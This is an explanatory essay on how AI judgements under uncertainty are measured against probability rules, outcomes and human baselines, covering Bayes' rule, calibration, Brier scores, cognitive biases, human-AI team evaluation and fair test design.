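# Comparing AI with human reasoning under uncertainty

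## Uncertain judgement and how it is scored

Reasoning under uncertainty means judging what is true, or what will happen, when the available facts do not settle the question. Doctors do this when they read an ambiguous scan, and banks do it when they review an unusual payment. AI systems, especially large language models, which generate text on request, now make many of the same judgements, and researchers compare their answers with those of people. Some comparisons test whether an AI system reasons correctly, others whether it reasons as people do, and others whether people can still check its conclusions. These questions can have different answers, though readers easily confuse them. A system can reason well but unlike a person, or it can make mistakes that a human reviewer would miss because people make them too.

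All such comparisons need a way to write a judgement down as a number, and a way to tell how good the number is.

### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

A probability can describe a frequency, such as the share of coin tosses that land heads, or how strongly someone believes a claim about a single case, such as that a particular defendant is guilty. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) explain in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that decision theory defines an idealised person's probability for an event by the bets they would accept on it. Someone who will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains has a probability of 0.7 for rain. Two people can have different probabilities for the same event without either being mistaken.

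New evidence should change these beliefs, and Bayes' rule fixes by how much. Suppose that 2% of the people a clinic screens have a certain condition. This figure is the base rate: how common the condition is before anyone looks at evidence about a particular patient. A test catches 90% of the people who have the condition and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. The test flags a patient. With H for "has the condition" and D for "the test flags the patient", the rule reads:

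P(H given D) = P(D given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(D given H) × P(H) + P(D given not H) × P(not H)]

The numerator is 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018. The denominator is 0.018 plus the false alarms, 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.098, which comes to 0.116. The patient's chance of having the condition is therefore 0.018 ÷ 0.116, or about 15.5%.

Most people find this probability surprisingly low, but counting people makes it easier to accept. Of 1,000 people screened, 20 have the condition, and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 healthy people, so 18 of the 116 flagged patients, or about 16%, are ill. If the base rate were 20%, a patient flagged by the same test would have a 69% chance of being ill.

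### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that puts the chance that the evidence supports a claim at 0.7 and, for the same case, the chance that it does not at 0.6. Those numbers should sum to one. A person who held them would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the evidence supports the claim and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not, and would lose 30 cents either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor whose beliefs break the rules of probability is always open to one.

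Requiring probabilities to be coherent, meaning that they obey the axioms of probability, is a weaker demand than it sounds. The computer scientist Davis points out in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* that with six pieces of evidence, a conclusion can have 64 different probabilities, one for each combination of the evidence, and the axioms allow any values for them. Tversky and Kahneman had made a similar point with a gambler who thinks tails is more likely after each run of heads. The gambler's probabilities can be coherent and conflict only with the knowledge that coin tosses are independent.

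A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. People are often poorly calibrated. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, participants gave ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time, but the true value fell outside them in about 30% of cases.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, because someone who gives every patient in the clinic a 2% chance of illness is perfectly calibrated and tells the doctor nothing. The Brier score measures accuracy in a way that rewards both calibration and the power to tell cases apart. For each question, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from the forecast, square the difference, and average over all the questions:

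Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.16, while a forecast of either 0.6 or 1.0 has an expected score of 0.20. Tournaments use the score to rank forecasters, including the "superforecasters" selected for outstanding records.

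Applied to the clinic's 1,000 patients, the score separates three ways of handling the test:

| Forecaster | Forecast for the 116 flagged | Forecast for the other 884 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the test | 2% | 2% | 0.0196 |
| Applies Bayes' rule | 15.5% | 0.2% | 0.0172 |
| Ignores the base rate | 90% | 0.2% | 0.0816 |

Taking a flag to mean a 90% chance of illness is much worse than ignoring the test. It is also incoherent for anyone who accepts the base rate, because 90% of the 116 flagged patients is more than 100 cases, and the group has only 20. By checking coherence, we can therefore tell that this forecast is inaccurate before any diagnoses come back.

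Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether this works for current language models. In one kind of item, the model was given reports on a claim from sources with known track records. In separate requests, Potash asked how likely the claim was, how likely it was that one source was careful, and how likely the claim would be if that source were careful or careless. The first answer should equal the probability implied by the others. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In all seven models tested, larger gaps were associated with larger errors against the known right answer (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). This correlation is partly arithmetic, because when two estimates of the same probability differ,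 at least one must be wrong. Agreement does not show that the estimates are right, since both can be the same wrong number.

### How people judge, and what the format changes

Studies of AI judgement take many of their tasks from psychology, especially from the "heuristics and biases" programme that Tversky and Kahneman began. They claimed that people replace hard questions about probability with easier ones. These shortcuts, or heuristics, usually work well but produce errors in predictable directions.

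One shortcut, which Kahneman and Tversky called representativeness, is to judge by resemblance. They told one group of subjects that a set of personality sketches described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group that it described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been 5.44 times higher in the first group, but both groups gave essentially the same answers. When a sketch was written to give no clue to the person's profession, subjects in both groups put the chance that the person was an engineer at 50%. With no sketch to read, they correctly answered 70% or 30%, depending on the mix they had been told.

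Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people wrongly think more English words begin with "r" than have it as their third letter, because it is easier to search for words by their first letter. Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate too close to a starting number. When subjects estimated the percentage of United Nations members that are African, their median answer was 25% after they watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10, and 45% after it stopped at 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

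The best-known reply came from Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*. They argued that nobody can conclude a mind lacks a method without giving it information in a form the method can use. A pocket calculator fed binary numbers produces garbage, even though it can multiply. For most of human history, they argued, people met uncertainty as a series of cases, never as percentages. Their main example was a mammography problem with a base rate of 1%, a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 9.6%. The probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer is 7.8%, but in an earlier study 95 of 100 physicians had put it between 70% and 80%. The problem is much easier with counts, because they already include the base rate. Out of 1,000 women, 8 have cancer and test positive, and 95 test positive without having cancer, so the answer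 is 8 out of 103.

They gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems of this kind, and credited an answer only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a Bayesian method. The share of answers that qualified was 16% when the problems used percentages and 46% when they used counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) later found the same 46% among physicians working from counts.

Later work has found the same effect, but a smaller one. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites pooled estimates that about 4% of people answer correctly when the problem uses percentages and 24% when it uses counts. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) found that many of those who fail with counts convert them back into percentages and then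 can't work out the answer.

Psychologists also disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer argues that they match the way people naturally gather experience. Others argue that counts help only because they show that one group is part of another (the ill among the flagged), so any display that shows this should work as well. Fenwick and colleagues treat the two explanations as compatible and stress that training, diagrams and skill with numbers raise scores even when the problem stays in percentages. On any of these views, the finding that "people neglect base rates" is incomplete unless it specifies which people were tested and in what format they saw the problem.

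The probabilities people state depend on the form of the question as well as the form of the evidence. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to estimate 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, by giving values they would back at odds of 9 to 1. A second group saw the first group's typical values and stated the odds themselves. The two tasks are logically the same, but the second group's median odds were 3 to 1. The first group was overconfident and the second too cautious. Davis draws the strong conclusion from results like this that people may have no stable number in mind before the experimenter asks for one, and that a different procedure will produce a different number.

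### Getting a probability from a language model

Much the same difficulty arises with language models. Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Researchers have three main ways to get a judgement about the world from such a model. They can ask it to write a number, which gives a stated probability. They can ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability the model assigns internally to the word "yes". Or they can ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes back.

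These methods measure different things. The probability of a word is how likely it is to come next in the text, which is only indirectly related to how likely the described event is. In *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat answered heads in every sample when asked to flip a coin, and four in every sample when asked to roll a die. Estimating the chance of heads by counting those answers would give 100%, but this reflects how the models choose answers and is little guide to the odds either would state.

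Li and colleagues compared two of the methods, internal and stated probabilities, on identical questions. They asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B whether a text had a given label and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities of "yes" should sum to one. On average, the sum was off by 0.293 for internal probabilities and by 0.122 for stated ones. In 196 of 480 pairs, the internal probabilities favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation. The model's apparent coherence therefore depended heavily on the method used.

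Even a single method can give different results depending on how it is applied. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) fixed the answers that five open models had given to factual questions and changed only the text placed before each answer when measuring the model's internal probability for it. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence figure. In 8 of the 20 pairings of a model with a question set, this change reversed whether stated or internal confidence looked better calibrated. This partly explains why earlier studies comparing the two contradict one another.

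Researchers once had good reason to prefer internal probabilities. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) found that these probabilities usually revealed a model's knowledge of English at least as well as direct questions did. They concluded that a bad answer does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. Psychologists similarly distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a given test, from competence, which is the ability the test is meant to reveal. But Hu and Levy studied grammar and word choice in models that are now old, and they noted that companies were already closing off access to internal probabilities.

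Newer models weaken the case further, because many of them write out their reasoning at length before they answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that such a model's uncertainty is spread over all of that reasoning, so the probability of the final word captures only a small part of it. Measuring agreement among repeated samples has not solved this problem. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), agreement was worse than stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones when both used the same number of samples. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested the older GPT-4.1-mini on 50 hard science questions and found agreement slightly ahead, but within the margin of error. It judged none of the methods reliable enough to use alone. For models that reason at length, a stated probability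 is often the most practical choice, though it still depends on the particular prompt.

### Three yardsticks

A researcher can compare a model's probability with the rules of probability, actual outcomes, and people's judgements.

Checks against the rules need only several related questions, with no outcomes or human participants, as in the tests by Potash and by Li and colleagues. These checks can show that something is wrong, but not that a judgement is sensible. Comparing judgements with the world is the most direct test of accuracy, but the experimenter must either use a task with fixed odds or wait for enough events to tell skill from luck.

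Comparing a model with people requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task. Sometimes human answers are the only possible standard. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asks models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and compares the results with published averages for people. The meaning of "likely" depends on how people use the word, so a model whose numbers were far from those averages would mislead its readers even if it reasoned well about probability.

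On the mammography problem, a model cannot both obey Bayes' rule and agree with most physicians, because the rule gives 7.8% and 95 of 100 physicians answered about 75%. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes 2024 work in which GPT-4's probabilities for related events failed to add up in much the same pattern as people's do. That is a defect for someone who wants a reliable forecaster, but it might suit a psychologist looking for a stand-in for human subjects.

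## Arguments for and against using people as the yardstick

Researchers often measure AI models against people, though this may seem odd when most physicians got the mammography problem badly wrong. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests of image-reading AI models and found that 49 gave a human baseline. The five main arguments for the practice rest on different premises, so a finding that refutes one may not weaken the others.

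### Replacing or advising a person

Suppose a county is considering software that recommends which arrestees should have to pay bail. Without the software, a judge will decide alone. Neither will be perfect, so the county needs to know whether the software would decide better than the judge or help the judge decide better. This argument for using people as the yardstick assumes that the people in the comparison are the ones who would otherwise do the work, that they and the AI face the same cases, and that someone can tell good decisions from bad ones. If any of these assumptions is false, the argument fails. For example, an AI that reads scans better than untrained volunteers may still be worse than the radiologists who would otherwise read them.

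Telling good decisions from bad is often the hardest part of comparing AI with people. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a formula scores arrestees on age and criminal history and recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. If the judge demands bail, nobody learns whether the person would have stayed out of trouble without it, which is the outcome needed to grade the decision.

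The researchers avoided this problem by showing the judge the recommendation in randomly chosen cases. The number of people who wrongly had to pay bail equals the number who would have behaved well if released without it, minus the number the judge did release without it who behaved well. Nobody knows the first number, but random selection makes it the same on average with and without the recommendation. It therefore cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other, so the researchers could measure the difference without knowing either rate.

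The formula's recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The formula never decided a case by itself, so the researchers could only calculate limits on how well it would have done, but they found it would have done worse than the judge, largely because it would have required bail from more people who would not have offended. A language model of the time would also have done worse than the judge. Comparing the judge with the formula alone would not have tested the option the county actually had, which was a judge who sees the formula's advice.

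### Questions with no agreed answer

No future event will settle whether a joke is in bad taste or an action is morally permissible. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's answers to such questions should be compared with the full spread of human answers, not scored against a single "correct" label. Participants in the study rated each item on a sliding scale and separately reported their confidence. Many were highly confident in a rating near the middle, so their answers reflected a considered view that the matter was one of degree, which a majority vote would have hidden.

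When nobody knows the answer yet, such as whether a government will fall within ten years, the argument for using people as the yardstick needs a stronger premise, that informed people are the most reliable guide available. That premise fails if their estimates are no better than guesses, or if they disagree so much that the average depends on whom the researcher invites. It also fails once an AI system has a better record than the experts on similar questions, because the system's disagreement with them is then no longer good evidence that it is wrong.

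### Errors that people can predict

People learn where their colleagues tend to make mistakes and check for them. Ying and colleagues argue that users could do the same with an AI system that reasons in human-like ways, because they could predict what it will do. The argument assumes that people expect machines to succeed and fail roughly as people do.

People generalise in consistent ways from a language model's answer to one question to how well it will answer another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, found this across 18,972 judgements. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. Generalising this way can make a more capable model worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can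 do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a hard problem may trust it with all of mathematics, and so get more wrong answers from it than from the first. Vafa and colleagues found that where mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them.

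Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI system's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if users cannot tell where it is unreliable.

However, people are likely to miss mistakes they would make themselves. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives formulas for calculating how much this matters. Suppose a person and an AI system each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions and they disagree on 32%. A referee who always picked the right side of a disagreement would be right on 96% of questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, both are wrong on 16.8% of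 questions, they disagree on only 6.4%, and the same referee would be right on 83.2%.

In practice, anyone choosing between a person's answer and an AI's has to rely on how confident each is. Using a standard model of confidence, Guo and colleagues prove that above a certain correlation between the person and the AI, no rule for combining their answers can beat the better of the two alone. The proof does not cover discussions in which the person and the AI arrive at an answer neither had before. Human-like errors should therefore help a user decide which tasks to hand over, but they are a drawback when the user's job is to catch mistakes.

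### Known human errors as a place to start looking

Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, so they may have learned human mistakes too. Testers can start with little effort from the mistakes that psychologists have spent decades cataloguing. This argument holds only if the text contains those errors, models learn them, and later training does not remove them.

One well-known error is the conjunction fallacy. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and most judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. The first can't be more likely than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

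In Potash's coherence tests on claims made up of several parts, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to rate the whole claim as more likely than their answers about its parts implied, as people do. Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to rate it as less likely. On items that described the evidence only in words, Gemini's answers were too low by the equivalent of about 8 percentage points near the middle of the scale. Ying and colleagues likewise describe the evidence on human-like errors as mixed. Known human errors are therefore useful for choosing the first tests, but testing only for them would miss any mistake that people do not make.

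### A familiar reference point

A score of 60% on a chemistry test means little to someone who does not know whether chemists typically score 40% or 90%. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that human comparisons matter especially to policymakers and the public, who already have a sense of what people can do.

The argument holds only if readers know which people took the test and how. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part and how they were recruited. Many reports omit such details, and of the 49 that *HumanVQA* found with a human baseline, only one stated a time limit for participants. STREAM also lets developers leave out the human comparison if they explain why and justify another reference point,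 so people are a convenient reference but not the only possible one.

Even a familiar yardstick can mislead. On a set of PhD-level science questions that Romero and colleagues mention, experts in the relevant fields average about 70%. A model that scores 75% is "above expert level" even though it gets a quarter of the answers wrong.

### Using the rules or the outcomes directly

Critics can argue that a human yardstick is unnecessary if the aim is correct judgement, because AI can be checked against the rules of probability and actual outcomes, which don't have human faults.

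Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested AI forecasters against the rules of probability. They measured how inconsistent a forecaster was by the profit that a Dutch book, a set of bets that wins whatever happens, would guarantee against it. This can be done before the outcome is known, so a forecast about 2028 can be graded today. The researchers applied ten kinds of check to forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores, and for some checks the correlation was above 0.9.

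Consistency checks can be used on systems that outperform every human expert, because a person can see that two answers contradict each other without knowing which is right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) found failures in such systems that people could verify.

Paleka and colleagues found that consistency helped to identify good forecasters. But when they built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to make them agree with each other, it became more consistent only on the checks they had tuned it for, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

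Outcomes are a better test of accuracy than human answers, but they can come late or, as in the bail hearings, remain unknown. They are also hard to interpret without a comparison. If every event on a list has a 70% chance of happening, the best expected Brier score is 0.21. If every event has a 90% chance, the best is 0.09. A score of 0.21 is the best one can expect on the first list but poor on the second, and in practice nobody knows the true chances. Giving people the same questions shows roughly how hard they were. This objection holds against treating human answers as the definition of accuracy, but outcomes and human baselines work best together.

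### How people reason and how they ought to

A second objection is that we cannot infer how anyone ought to reason from how people do reason. Philosophers call this inference the is/ought fallacy. For example, physicians gave answers of about 75% on the mammography problem, but that did not make 75% correct.

A defender of the human yardstick could argue that people's apparent errors are rational. If so, matching people would be nearly the same as reasoning correctly. Many researchers in Bayesian cognitive science, who model the mind as a system that updates probabilities, have tried to show this. In *Critique of pure Bayesian cognitive science*, Crupi and Calzavarini (2023) explain where they think this work has gone wrong.

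In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason published a puzzle in which four cards show E, K, 2 and 7. Every card pairs a letter with a number, one on the front and one on the back. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number behind it. Only E and 7 can prove the rule false. Almost everyone picks E, but most people also pick 2, and few pick 7. Wason concluded that people look for examples that fit a rule and neglect those that could refute it.

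Oaksford and Chater proposed a kinder explanation in 1994. People may treat the four cards as a sample from a large deck and choose the ones that would most reduce their uncertainty about the deck. If vowels and even numbers are rare in that deck (22% and 27% of cards, for instance), the most useful cards are E, 2, 7 and K, in that order. How often people choose each card follows the same order, so on this account their choices are rational.

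Crupi and Calzavarini see nothing wrong with building such a model, but they object to an argument often made for it. The model's fit to the results is weak evidence because researchers adjusted its assumptions until it fit, and Wason's explanation fits the results too. Some researchers then prefer the Bayesian model because it portrays people as rational. But the fact that a way of thinking would be rational is no evidence that people think that way. This argument reverses the usual is-ought mistake by using a claim about how people should think to settle how they do think.

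A newer version of the approach holds that people make the best use of limited time and mental resources. Crupi and Calzavarini answer that such limits do not explain all human errors and conclude that some systematic violations of the rules are real. Even if the newer version were right, the errors would be excusable only in a reasoner with human limits, and a language model has different limits.

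Some researchers accept Bayesian mathematics but want models that make new predictions. In the Linda problem, people judge "bank teller and feminist" to be more probable than "bank teller". These researchers suggest that people confuse how strongly Linda's description supports each statement with how probable the statement is. The description supports "feminist" but has nothing to do with shoes. The theory therefore predicts that people will make the mistake less often with "bank teller and owns a pair of black shoes", even though they think Linda is more likely to own black shoes than to be a feminist. Experiments confirmed this. The theory explains why people make the mistake, but still treats it as a mistake.

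The is/ought objection defeats the claim that people set the standard of correct reasoning, but few of the arguments for using people as the yardstick depend on that claim. A county choosing between a judge and a formula needs to know which makes fewer mistakes, and both may make many. Users can try to predict a model's errors without thinking they are justified. The argument from questions with no agreed answer is more vulnerable to the objection. If such a question has a right answer that is unknown, human opinion is evidence about that answer, and better evidence can overrule it.

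### Like answers from unlike processes

Two systems can give the same answer for different reasons. Roundtable's *AI Capability isn't Humanness*, an essay by three cognitive scientists at a software company, argues that the resemblance between people and language models is largely superficial. People work with small memories, narrow attention and short deadlines, while a model learns from billions of pieces of text and processes its whole input in parallel. According to the essay, agreement between the two often disappears when a situation is new or ambiguous.

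The essay also predicts that models will become less human-like as they grow. Its main evidence is two studies in which newer or larger models did not necessarily agree with people more. These results undermine the idea that growth makes models more human-like, but they do not show that it makes them less so. The company has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells software that checks whether an online user is human.

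The more basic claim, that capability differs from human-likeness, does not depend on the prediction. Ying and colleagues call a system "human-level" if it is at least as accurate as people, and "human-like" if its errors, uncertainty and spread of answers are similar to people's. A system can be one without being the other. They add that even human-like answers can come from an entirely different internal process, as the philosopher Ned Block pointed out in 1981.

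If an AI system makes better decisions than a judge on a fair sample of a court's cases, how it reaches them matters little for cases of the same kind. It matters a great deal when the cases change, because past agreement with people is then a much weaker reason to expect future agreement. Researchers can partly test whether a model reasons as people do by adding or removing information and comparing how people and the model react, as Ying and colleagues recommend. A model that reaches human-like answers by another route may ignore a detail that changes people's minds, although no set of such tests can cover every future case.

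### Demands that are too high or too low

Comparisons with people can also be unfair, in either direction. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people a sample of questions from nine published AI tests. On average, people agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, the figure was 45%, which is worse than guessing. One remark read, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official answer was "unsupportive", but people rated the remark 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average. A "human-like" model should therefore not be expected to score 100% on these tests, because it would have to agree with answers that many people reject.

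People may also forgive each other more readily than they forgive machines. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people turned against a forecasting algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

A human benchmark can just as easily be too low. Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers often compare their models with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, colleagues or online workers. A model can beat such a group without reasoning nearly as well as the best people, and a different group might have beaten the model.

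Their remedy is a scale based on the whole world's population. The difficulty of a question is the negative logarithm of the share of people who could answer it. With base 10, a question that one person in 10 can answer is at level 1, and one that one in 100 can answer is at level 2. Nobody has tested the whole world, so the researchers use a language model to adjust test-takers' results for how they differ from the world population in age, schooling and language. They checked the method by predicting the results of full samples from those of smaller groups, and report low errors for the best versions. The scale makes "human level" far more precise, but its values depend on a model's estimates about people nobody tested. It also compares AI with people in general, while a hospital that wants to replace a radiologist needs a comparison with radiologists.

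Stating who took part and under what conditions removes much of the unfairness in comparing AI with people. Some would remain, because researchers can mistake an unfamiliar way of solving a problem for a failure (anthropocentric bias), and because poor performance does not always mean a lack of competence.

### Testing teams instead of rivals

The objections so far concern what a comparison with people can prove. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) are more worried about what such comparisons encourage. AI researchers usually treat a problem as solved once a system working alone beats people working alone, which Kulveit and colleagues call the "Replacement Paradigm". They want the field to concentrate on how well people and AI systems work together.

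One argument against using people as the yardstick is that developers build what the tests reward, and a contest between an AI and a person, each working alone, rewards systems that can do without the person. Economists distinguish technologies that substitute for workers, which can push down wages and cost jobs, from those that complement workers, which tend to make them more productive and create new tasks. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if tests favour substitutes, developers will produce more of them, and people will lose income, skills and eventually influence.

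Solo tests also don't measure abilities that matter to a colleague, such as asking a good question, admitting uncertainty or helping someone learn. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others showing that training an AI system to be as accurate as possible on its own can make the team of human and AI perform worse. They also point out that tests for dangerous abilities already measure such teams, for example by estimating how much a model would help someone design a biological weapon.

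The proposed measures fall into three groups. The first covers the team's results, including quality, speed and reliability. The second covers the effects on the person: what they learn, how hard they work mentally, whether they trust the AI to the right degree and whether they still feel in control. The third covers the collaboration, such as how smoothly the partners communicate and recover from misunderstandings. How much each measure matters depends on the job. For a person who supervises an AI system, the most important are how many errors they catch and how long they can stay attentive.

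Kulveit and colleagues would keep solo tests. A self-driving car, for example, must be able to drive safely by itself, even though it shares the road with people and has human operators. They propose three tiers of evaluation. The first uses solo tests, which are fast and cheap, to screen for basic ability. The second uses substitutes for real teams, such as AI simulations of human users, to try out designs at moderate cost. The third has real people work with the system. Because this is slow and expensive, they reserve it for systems close to release and for setting a first baseline in a new field.

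The tiers are part of their answer to the most obvious objection, which is cost. Researchers can run a fixed set of questions in hours, but a study with people needs ethical approval, recruitment and supervision. Kulveit and colleagues give four replies:

- The benefits of AI that strengthens people's abilities justify the expense.
- Researchers can share the cost through common platforms and outside recruiters, as drug companies do for clinical trials. LMArena, a public website where visitors vote on models' answers, shows that large numbers of people will take part.
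- Simulated users can stand in for people in early rounds.
- Small, simple studies can come first, with larger ones only for promising systems.

The last reply is the most convincing because it limits the expensive studies to the cases where their results matter most. The first assumes the benefits that the studies are supposed to measure. The third is risky because, as Kulveit and colleagues concede, simulated users probably show too little of people's biases, tiredness, emotions and variety. Tired and biased users are the ones likely to miss an AI system's mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore allow simulations for screening but not as a replacement for real participants.

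Critics object that people vary too much for results to be repeatable. Proponents answer that psychology has standard remedies, such as larger samples and testing the same person under several conditions. They add that researchers will first need a way to measure how skilled each participant is at working with AI.

A proposed first test would have programmers fix real bugs in public software under four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working together live, and the two taking turns. Researchers would record how many bugs were fixed under each condition, how long it took, and how often people were right to accept or overrule the AI. The programmers would also solve problems without help before and after the test, to show whether working with the AI had improved or weakened their skills.

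The claim that tests steer the whole technology towards replacing people is the least certain step in the argument. Kulveit and colleagues rely on economic models in which incentives shape what inventors produce, but acknowledge that these models seldom cover leaderboards or test design. They also cite an Anthropic report that classed 52% of the tasks people bring to its models as assisting a person, up from 47% in 2025. The share rose while tests of AI working alone were still the norm.

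The case for including an AI working alone in every team test is much stronger. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the two working alone. Only 171 of the results included an AI working alone, so most of the experiments could not detect this loss.

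The loss depends on whether the person or the AI is stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports figures from Vaccaro and colleagues' earlier analysis of 106 experiments. When the person was better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. AI will more often be the stronger of the two as it improves, and fair tests of teams may then favour replacing people, which Kulveit and colleagues hope to avoid. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work between person and AI did better than those that did not. Dividing the work may therefore offer an alternative to replacement, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the pattern does not prove it caused the improvement. The other measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as whether people keep their skills and their sense of control, could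 also justify keeping a person involved even if that reduces accuracy somewhat.

### Matching the yardstick to the purpose

| Purpose of the comparison | Yardstick it calls for |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether an AI system should replace a person | The people who now do the work, on the same cases, with outcomes as the measure of success |
| Deciding whether it should advise a person | Three arrangements side by side: the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI |
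| Finding out whether its probabilities are accurate | Actual outcomes, with people's scores on the same questions to show how hard they were |
| Finding faults before outcomes are known | The rules of probability, with known human errors as the first things to test |
| Judging answers on taste or morals | The full spread of answers from a stated group of people |
| Simulating people in research | People's errors, uncertainty and variety, as well as their typical answers |
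| Making its mistakes predictable to users | Users' predictions of where it will fail, against where it does fail |
| Explaining its abilities to the public or lawmakers | A stated human baseline, or a scale based on a known population |
| Designing AI to work with people | The team's results, and the effects on the person's skills, trust and control |

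## What makes a comparison between people and AI fair

Even when researchers compare an AI system with the right people for the purpose, the result depends on how they run the test. *HumanVQA* split 960 questions about images among 100 people online and put the same questions to 20 AI models. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, they answered 66.9% correctly, and 13 of the models did better. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they answered 81.0% correctly, and only 6 models did better.

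### Who takes the test

Many studies recruit crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. Their scores show roughly what adults without special training can do after brief instructions. Experts' scores show what professionals would do, and people selected for outstanding records, such as superforecasters, come close to the best that people can do.

Even experts can be a weak comparison if they work in unusual conditions. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) discusses a 2023 study of 195 medical questions from a public Reddit forum. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT 3.5's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the physicians' replies. Those physicians were answering strangers on the internet, so their replies are poor evidence of how well doctors answer their own patients. Experts also know some topics in their field better than others. In an invented example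 that *STREAM (ChemBio)* uses to illustrate good reporting, microbiologists average 71.2% on questions about one topic and 58.3% on another. A model that scored 65% on both would beat them only on the second.

Choosing top performers also introduces the problem of luck. If 1,024 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, one of them on average will get all ten right. A researcher who reported that person's perfect score as the best that people can do would set an impossible standard for the model. Researchers need to retest top performers on new questions after selecting them, and do the same for an AI system they picked as the best of 20.

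### One forecaster or a crowd

Researchers also have to decide how to combine people's answers. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. Their mean forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16, which is better than their average score even though no one has new information.

With squared errors, this happens whenever people disagree:

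average score of the individuals = score of their average forecast + variance of their forecasts

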